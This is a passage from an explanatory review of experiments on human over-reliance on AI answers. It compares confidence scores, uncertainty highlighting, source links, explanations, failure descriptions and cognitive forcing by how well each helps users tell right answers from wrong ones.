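People did significantly better with the 55% AI than with the three 66% AIs whose confidence was less informative. They could not have reached 78% by always following that AI or by always ignoring it, so they must have been choosing when to follow it.

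The advantage of informative confidence depends on the user having a reasonable alternative to the AI's answer. According to Li and Steyvers's analysis, a person who knows nothing about the question should always follow the AI, so the more accurate AI is better for her regardless of how informative its confidence is. Many chatbot users are in that position, but informative confidence could still help them decide when to consult another person or system.

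### Confidence that points the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered each puzzle alone. They then saw a simulated AI's advice, expressed with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles.

According to the paper's summary, accuracy improved by 20% with well-calibrated confidence and by 2% with miscalibrated confidence. Both figures are in percentage points, because each is the average difference between the share of right answers before and after the advice. A person who started at 26%, the average in a pilot study, would rise to 46% with a gain of 20 points, but only to 31% with a relative gain of 20%.

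Fregosi and colleagues applied the term "calibrated" to single pieces of advice, though it normally describes a set of answers. They called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Every participant saw eight cases of calibrated advice, seven of miscalibrated advice and five with medium confidence, so the experiment did not compare a well-calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one. The result shows how much better people do when a confidence label matches whether the advice is right than when it doesn't.

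The high and low confidence labels matched whether the advice was right in only eight of the session's 15 cases, yet people followed them. When right advice came with low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer ended up wrong more often than right, whereas with high confidence they more often ended up right. High confidence also made people more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one.

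People rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 compared with 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence matched the correctness of the advice made much less difference (2.21 compared with 2.09). Some of the gap in accuracy may come from differences between the puzzles, because everyone saw the same advice and confidence on a given puzzle.

### Highlighting uncertain words

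*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an early test with an AI search tool, found that color-coding possibly incorrect information helped people spot errors substantially more often and make more accurate decisions.

Later experiments have been less encouraging. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and answered again. They saw one of four versions:

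- plain advice
- advice with a disclaimer asking them to verify it
- advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink
- an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left them to work out the conclusion

The table covers cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, a person counts as relying on the AI if she moved more than halfway to the AI's estimate. The d′ and c values are calculated from the published rates, as in the earlier discussion of relative reliance.

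| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, plain advice | 56% | 34% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| LSAT, disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| LSAT, highlighting | 38% | 48% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| LSAT, implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Jars, plain advice | 61% | 20% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars, disclaimer | 53% | 26% | 0.57 | −0.36 |
| Jars, highlighting | 58% | 20% | 0.64 | −0.52 |
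| Jars, implicit answer | 45% | 55% | 0.00 | 0.13 |

On the LSAT questions, highlighting significantly reduced over-reliance, while under-reliance rose by a non-significant 14 points. Highlighting seems mostly to have made people more cautious, since c (caution) rose by 0.41 and d′ (discernment) by only 0.10. On the jar task, highlighting changed little. The implicit answer significantly reduced over-reliance in both tasks, but on the jar task it also appeared to remove people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

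The disclaimer did best on the LSAT questions, where Bo and colleagues found a significant improvement in appropriate reliance (p = 0.04). They measured this as the rate at which people followed good advice divided by the rate at which they followed bad advice. Caution alone can raise that ratio. If a user's d′ stays at 1, moving c from −0.5 to 0 raises the ratio from 1.7 to 2.2. Estimated d′ also rose with the disclaimer, which caution would not explain, but this result comes from two questions and did not recur with the jars.

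Bo and colleagues define these rates slightly differently from Schemmer and colleagues, because they also count a switch from one wrong LSAT answer to another as over-reliance. Participants got only 36% of the LSAT questions right at first, so such switches could be common.

Highlighting may work better for some errors than for others. Bo and colleagues highlighted tokens (words or parts of words) to which the language model had assigned a low probability. This could catch a wrong product specification in a search result, which may be a single improbable number, but miss a faulty logical argument, which may contain no improbable words. A word may also be improbable only because several others would have worked equally well. The researchers did not tell participants how the software chose what to highlight.

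Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail in uncertainty displays. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words.

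| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 83% | 52% | 0.90 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 0.87 |
| Words | 89% | 57% | 1.02 |

There is no good evidence that any of the displays affected discernment, since none significantly changed the gap between how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones. Shading words made people accept more answers overall (73%, compared with 67% without a display) but did not make them more accurate. In the LSAT experiment, by contrast, highlighting had made people more cautious. Some of the medical participants may have assumed that unshaded words had been verified, as readers sometimes do with unlabeled headlines.

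Showing a confidence score for each reasoning step made people less sure of their own answers but also less likely to check outside sources. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let people judge reliability without outside sources. If so, the scores were a poor substitute, because people who saw them answered no more accurately than people who didn't.

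A chatbot can also express doubt in words. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Blanchard and colleagues describe another study in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. Both methods help users pick out wrong answers only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

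### How informative is a language model's confidence?

Language models' stated confidence is usually somewhat informative, but much less so than the best scores in the dot experiment. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) tested 33 models in March and April 2026 on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. For each question, the model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

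The AUC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model whose confidence did no better than chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored 0.649. By the formulas above, a user with a d′ of 1 could raise it to at most about 1.58 with Opus 4.6's confidence and 1.14 with GPT-5.4's. Both figures assume that the user judges independently of the model and gives its confidence the ideal weight.

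Confidence was most informative on applied and professional questions, with an average AUC of 0.75, and least informative on formal reasoning and natural science (both 0.66). A user who learned how far to trust a model's confidence on legal questions might therefore trust it too much on mathematics. The ranking of subjects was fairly stable for the 33 models as a group, but Cacioli warns against relying on any single model's profile.

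Newer models have since replaced many of these, and their accuracy can make the AUC hard to measure. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.92 for four GPT models. GPT-5.5 had no AUC because it answered all 108 questions correctly, leaving no wrong answers to compare with right ones.

The result also depends on how researchers obtain the confidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that stated confidence and confidence calculated from token probabilities measure different things, and that models are mostly overconfident when asked to state theirs. Training can help. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), small models often gave right and wrong answers similar confidence at first, but reached an AUC of about 0.75 after training.

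### Errors made with high confidence

A confidence display can be informative on average and still lead users to accept the errors that are hardest to catch. Suppose ten of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, and the display shows low confidence for six fairly obvious errors and high confidence for the other four, which are convincing. Without the display, a user who reads carefully catches five of the obvious errors and two of the convincing ones, so she misses three. With the display, she rejects all six obvious errors but stops questioning high-confidence answers, so she misses all four convincing ones.

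More accurate models do not necessarily avoid this problem. Cacioli looked at 321 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. Its successor, Gemma 4 31B, got 83% of them right. But the newer model also wrongly answered 32 questions that the older one had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 91.

Gemma's AUC rose from 0.565 to 0.771 between the two versions, mostly because the newer model made fewer confident errors. There was little sign that it had become less confident in the errors that remained. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 still missed many of the questions that version 4.1 had confidently answered wrong, but its average confidence in those answers fell from 89 to 81. Users could benefit from both changes, but only lower confidence in the remaining errors warns users about them.

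### Can users learn what a confidence score means?

People can learn to interpret even misleading confidence scores if they get immediate feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged over 50 rounds whether an AI's answer was right, and they found out after each judgment whether they had been correct. The AI was right half the time. Its answers again concerned moving dots, but this time every color had the same number of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help.

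The meaning of the AI's confidence scores varied across four versions of the study. In the standard version, right answers usually had scores above 50% and wrong answers had scores below it. In two other versions, all the scores were too high or too low. In the reversed version, the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

| | Correct judgments, first ten rounds | Correct judgments, last ten rounds |
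|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With standard confidence, they went from accepting 72% of right answers to 90%, and from accepting 48% of wrong answers to 18%. This raised d′, a measure of discernment, from about 0.6 to 2.2. With reversed confidence, d′ rose from −0.4 to 1.0. It was negative at first because people accepted a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

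Not everyone learned the reversed pattern. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people who saw it were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% of people in each of the other groups. People seem to start by assuming that higher confidence means higher accuracy, and some never abandon that assumption.

These results suggest that users can compensate for scores that are consistently too high or too low, so poor calibration need not be a lasting problem. But learning was unusually easy in this experiment because feedback was immediate and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones far better than those of any model in Cacioli's study. A chatbot user may learn about an error weeks later or not at all. If she has accepted several confident errors without discovering them, she will come to trust high confidence more than she should.

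Users can also learn from an AI's mistakes without any confidence display, but they may adjust their trust in the tool as a whole rather than in particular answers. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people bid for the chance to use an AI tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen it fail once in ten attempts bid an average of 27 cents. The average was 24 cents after three failures and 21 cents after five.

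If the tool's success rate had stayed the same, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure, 35 after three and 25 after five. Bids fell by 6 cents while this value fell by 20. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions and may have expected to do worse than the demonstration.

People bid an average of 23 cents after watching the tool fail on simple diagrams and 25 cents after watching it fail on complex ones, which was not a significant difference. These averages combine bids for both kinds of diagram, so they don't show whether people had learned when to use the tool. Researchers would need to check whether people who had watched it fail on complex diagrams bid less only for complex diagrams.

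## Which designs help users check AI answers?

Links to accurate sources have the best evidence for helping people tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, even though most people in the main experiment never opened a link. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail have produced smaller or less consistent gains, as have interfaces that make people think before they accept an answer. Written explanations mostly make people accept more answers, both right and wrong.

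### When is a check worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a choice about effort. Accepting an answer costs nothing at the time, whereas checking it takes time and concentration. People weigh the two, usually without noticing that they are doing so. A check is worthwhile when:

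chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a chatbot gives an office worker 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and each wrong answer she accepts takes her 30 minutes to fix. Checking an answer takes five minutes and always catches an error, but it saves her only three minutes on average (10% of 30), so she is better off not checking. The table shows how different designs could change this result.

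| | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Five-minute check of every answer | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| One-minute check of every answer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Five-minute check of the 20 riskiest answers | 100 | 60 | 160 |

A link to the right paragraph of the staff handbook might cut each check to one minute, which would make every answer worth checking. Alternatively, a note that the chatbot often gets expenses rules wrong might direct her to 20 answers that contain eight of the ten errors. Checking one of those answers takes five minutes and saves an expected 12 minutes.

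Designers can also make people think about an answer before accepting it, which researchers call cognitive forcing. If an interface forced this worker to spend five minutes on every answer, she would catch all ten errors but still end up 200 minutes worse off than if she had checked nothing.

### Explanations that expose an error

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. In most of the experiments, a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of directions ("left, up, right..."). When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

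Highlighted routes reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Solving a small maze takes little more effort than following the highlighted route. Written directions were harder to follow and did not reduce over-reliance in mazes of any size. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In an exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version.

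The main outcome was over-reliance, but in an exploratory analysis, highlighted routes also made people more accurate overall in the largest mazes. Four out of five suggestions were right, so simply rejecting more of them would probably have lowered accuracy, and the improvement therefore hints at better discernment.

These explanations worked because they contained a visible mistake whenever the suggestion was wrong. But a chatbot can give a fluent, consistent argument for a false answer, and a reader who follows every step may find nothing wrong.

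Even explanations that people understand well can fail to improve how they rely on AI. Casolin and colleagues gave 274 people an AI's advice, either alone or with explanations that highlighted important features, showed similar examples, or did both. None of the explanations improved any kind of reliance. Those with examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand, but they were also associated with more reliance on wrong advice.

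### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Participants could open the links but not search the web themselves.

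The d′ and c values in the table come from the published acceptance rates.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Two of the d′ values are negative because the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the correct ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly.

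Explanations made people less cautious, raising acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by almost five. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65% to 28%. People could not tell good explanations from bad ones, rating those for right answers at 5.52 on a seven-point scale and those for wrong answers at 5.51.

To produce the wrong explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer to each of the study's 12 questions was correct, and it gave a plausible paragraph every time. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, while sources reduce the effort of checking.

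Showing sources without an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten points. Acceptance of right answers rose by six points, although that increase was not significant by itself. The two changes differed significantly (p = 0.002), which suggests better discernment. Users' overall caution hardly changed.

The best display still depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If acceptance rates stayed the same, people would do better with sources alone than with explanations alone only when the chatbot was right less than about 75% of the time. Above that level, explanations would lead people to accept more additional right answers than additional wrong ones. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, people would be right 69% of the time with sources alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both.

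### Do people open the sources?

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had them. Overall, participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that offered any.

Participants had little reason to check sources more often, since they received a flat payment and took about two minutes to answer when they opened a source, compared with one minute when they didn't. People open sources more often in other settings, such as the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT in front of a researcher, and they checked sources about 64% of the time.

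People who opened a source were more accurate, but they still made many mistakes. When Theta was wrong, they gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. When Theta was right, the figures were 82% and 75%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6 with a source opened and about zero without. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

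Even after opening a source, people accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Some may have glanced at the page without finding the relevant sentence. A link that opened at that sentence would come closest to a highlighted route through a maze, because the reader could see at once whether the source supported the answer.

This assumes that the source is real and relevant. The links in the experiment came from the AI search engine Perplexity, and Kim and colleagues found that they tended to be accurate. But their paper also describes an evaluation by Liu and colleagues, which found that popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made statements that their sources did not support. It also cites a case study in which ChatGPT invented medical references. Newer systems may do better, but a reader who treats a link as proof without opening it will not catch either problem. Bad links could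 even reduce discernment by making wrong answers look well supported.

### Contradictions that readers can see

A chatbot's explanation sometimes shows that its answer is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half.

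People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Checking for contradictions took almost no effort because it required no outside source, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations.

This result concerns only over-reliance, because no explanation for a right answer contradicted itself. A chatbot can get a detail wrong and still reach the right answer, which readers might then reject. The contradictions also occurred naturally on three questions, whose wrong answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

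Kim and colleagues propose software that finds and highlights contradictions. This would make checking easier and direct users to suspect passages, but to show whether it improves discernment, a study would need to include correct answers that contain contradictions. The software would not flag the other nine explanations, which were wrong but consistent.

### Telling users where an AI fails

A company could also describe to users the kinds of answers its AI tends to get wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such descriptions with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labeling satellite images and identifying birds. People worked without AI, with a simulated AI alone, or with the simulated AI and the descriptions.

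Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one weak category and one of five in another. For the ten items in the weak categories, people in the last group saw a message such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

| Task | Overall accuracy with descriptions | Accuracy in the weak categories, compared with AI alone |
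|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Higher than without AI, but not significantly higher than with AI alone | No significant change |
| Satellite images | No significant differences | No significant change |
| Birds | Higher than without AI, but not significantly higher than with AI alone | Higher for woodpeckers, no significant change for wrens |

The woodpecker result is the best evidence that descriptions can help. People who saw only the AI's suggestion did worse on woodpeckers than people who had no AI. Those who also saw the description did better than the suggestion-only group, and no worse on the ordinary items. This suggests better discernment, but the gain appeared in only one of the six weak categories. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed moderate gains. Blanchard and colleagues overstate the result when they summarize the study as showing improvement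 across all three tasks.

A description helps only if people can act on it. Participants could tell two woodpeckers apart once they knew to look. They labeled about 90% of satellite images correctly on their own, so they had little need for a warning. With hotel reviews, they seem not to have known what to do when the AI was probably wrong. Each review was either real or fake, so in the category where the AI was 20% accurate, choosing the opposite of its answer would have been right 80% of the time.

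Cabrera and colleagues also suggest that the descriptions made people rely more on the AI for the ordinary items, which had no message. This extra reliance would resemble the implied truth effect, and it would have been justified, because the AI was right on 95% of those items. But the difference from AI alone was not significant in any task.

Unlike a general warning, this kind of description gives the user a reason to demand more evidence for identifying a bird as a woodpecker than as a gull, though she still has to find the error herself.

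Someone also has to find the AI's weak spots and measure them. To estimate an error rate of about 20% to within five percentage points, a company would need to check about 250 answers in each category, or about 2,500 for ten categories. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that quality testers, subject experts and even users could help find patterns of failure. They also recommend telling users only about common or serious failures, in simple terms, so that they don't start ignoring the messages.

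Each new version of the model needs new measurements, because an out-of-date description of its failures could lead users to check answers that have become reliable and trust others that have become worse. Developers might prefer to fix the failures they find, but this can require expensive training data and may cause new failures elsewhere. Descriptions are therefore most practical for a tool with infrequent updates and a narrow purpose, since a general chatbot has far more kinds of request to test.

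### Making people think before they accept

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty judgments. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this idea to AI advice. The study asked people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographed meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

In the forcing designs, people had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. In the ordinary designs, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. The analysis covered 199 people, and the table compares how well they chose the ingredient to remove.

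| | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not improve overall accuracy, so people must have used correct advice less. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and about 67% with forcing. Discernment (d′) was therefore roughly 0.2 with the ordinary designs and 0.5 with forcing, while caution (c) rose from about −0.5 to −0.2. Forcing probably made people more cautious and may have made them a little more discerning, but Buçinca and colleagues did not test the change in discernment.

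The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking users to answer first. Over-reliance fell significantly only among people who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort, from 77% to 57%. Those people also liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, so if a company made forcing optional, the users it helps most might turn it off.

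Tests of forcing designs with language models have not shown a clear gain. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone gave their own answer first, yet over-reliance on plain advice remained high. On the law school questions, participants' final answers were 46% correct across all versions, but would have been 62% correct if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. The "implicit answer" design, another kind of forcing, reduced over-reliance but worsened discernment on the jar task.

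In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work. They showed 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

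People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who considered changes accepted the most. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise. The results therefore do not show that the assumptions exercise was better than no exercise, although according to the paper's abstract it "most effectively reduced overreliance". Under-reliance, measured on the two error-free tasks, did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

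A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes the results harder to interpret because it reverses two findings from the raw data. The group that did the assumptions exercise had the highest accuracy in the raw data, but after adjustment the exercise is associated with significantly less accurate feedback than no exercise. The analysis also reverses the raw finding that people were less accurate on tasks with errors. Both reversals would make sense if the statistical model had predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback, in which case the adjusted results would favor the assumptions exercise. Checking the data could settle whether this happened.

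### Which designs have the best evidence?

The ranking below reflects how strong the evidence is that each design improves discernment, not how large the improvement might be.

| Rank | Design | Evidence on discernment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Links to accurate sources | Significant gain in one randomized experiment with a chatbot's answers |
| 2 | Descriptions of failure patterns | Better correction of errors in one of six weak categories |
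| 3 | Cognitive forcing | Possible small gain with food choices, inconsistent results with language models |
| 4 | Ordinary written explanations | Mostly greater acceptance of both right and wrong answers |

Sources rank first because Kim and colleagues measured acceptance of both right and wrong answers and tested whether the two changed differently. The lead is narrow because it depends on one experiment with unusually hard questions and good links. Descriptions rank slightly above forcing because they helped users with woodpeckers without a measurable loss on other birds, whereas users in the main forcing experiment did better when the advice was wrong but worse when it was right. Forcing has the better evidence for a company that only wants to reduce over-reliance and can tolerate users rejecting more right answers.

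The ranking leaves out visible contradictions because the evidence on them covers only wrong answers. It also leaves out explanations that expose an error at a glance, such as a route through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their experiments to measure over-reliance, and the rise in accuracy came from an exploratory analysis. These explanations may deserve a higher rank than ordinary ones, but only for tasks in which a wrong answer produces a visible error.
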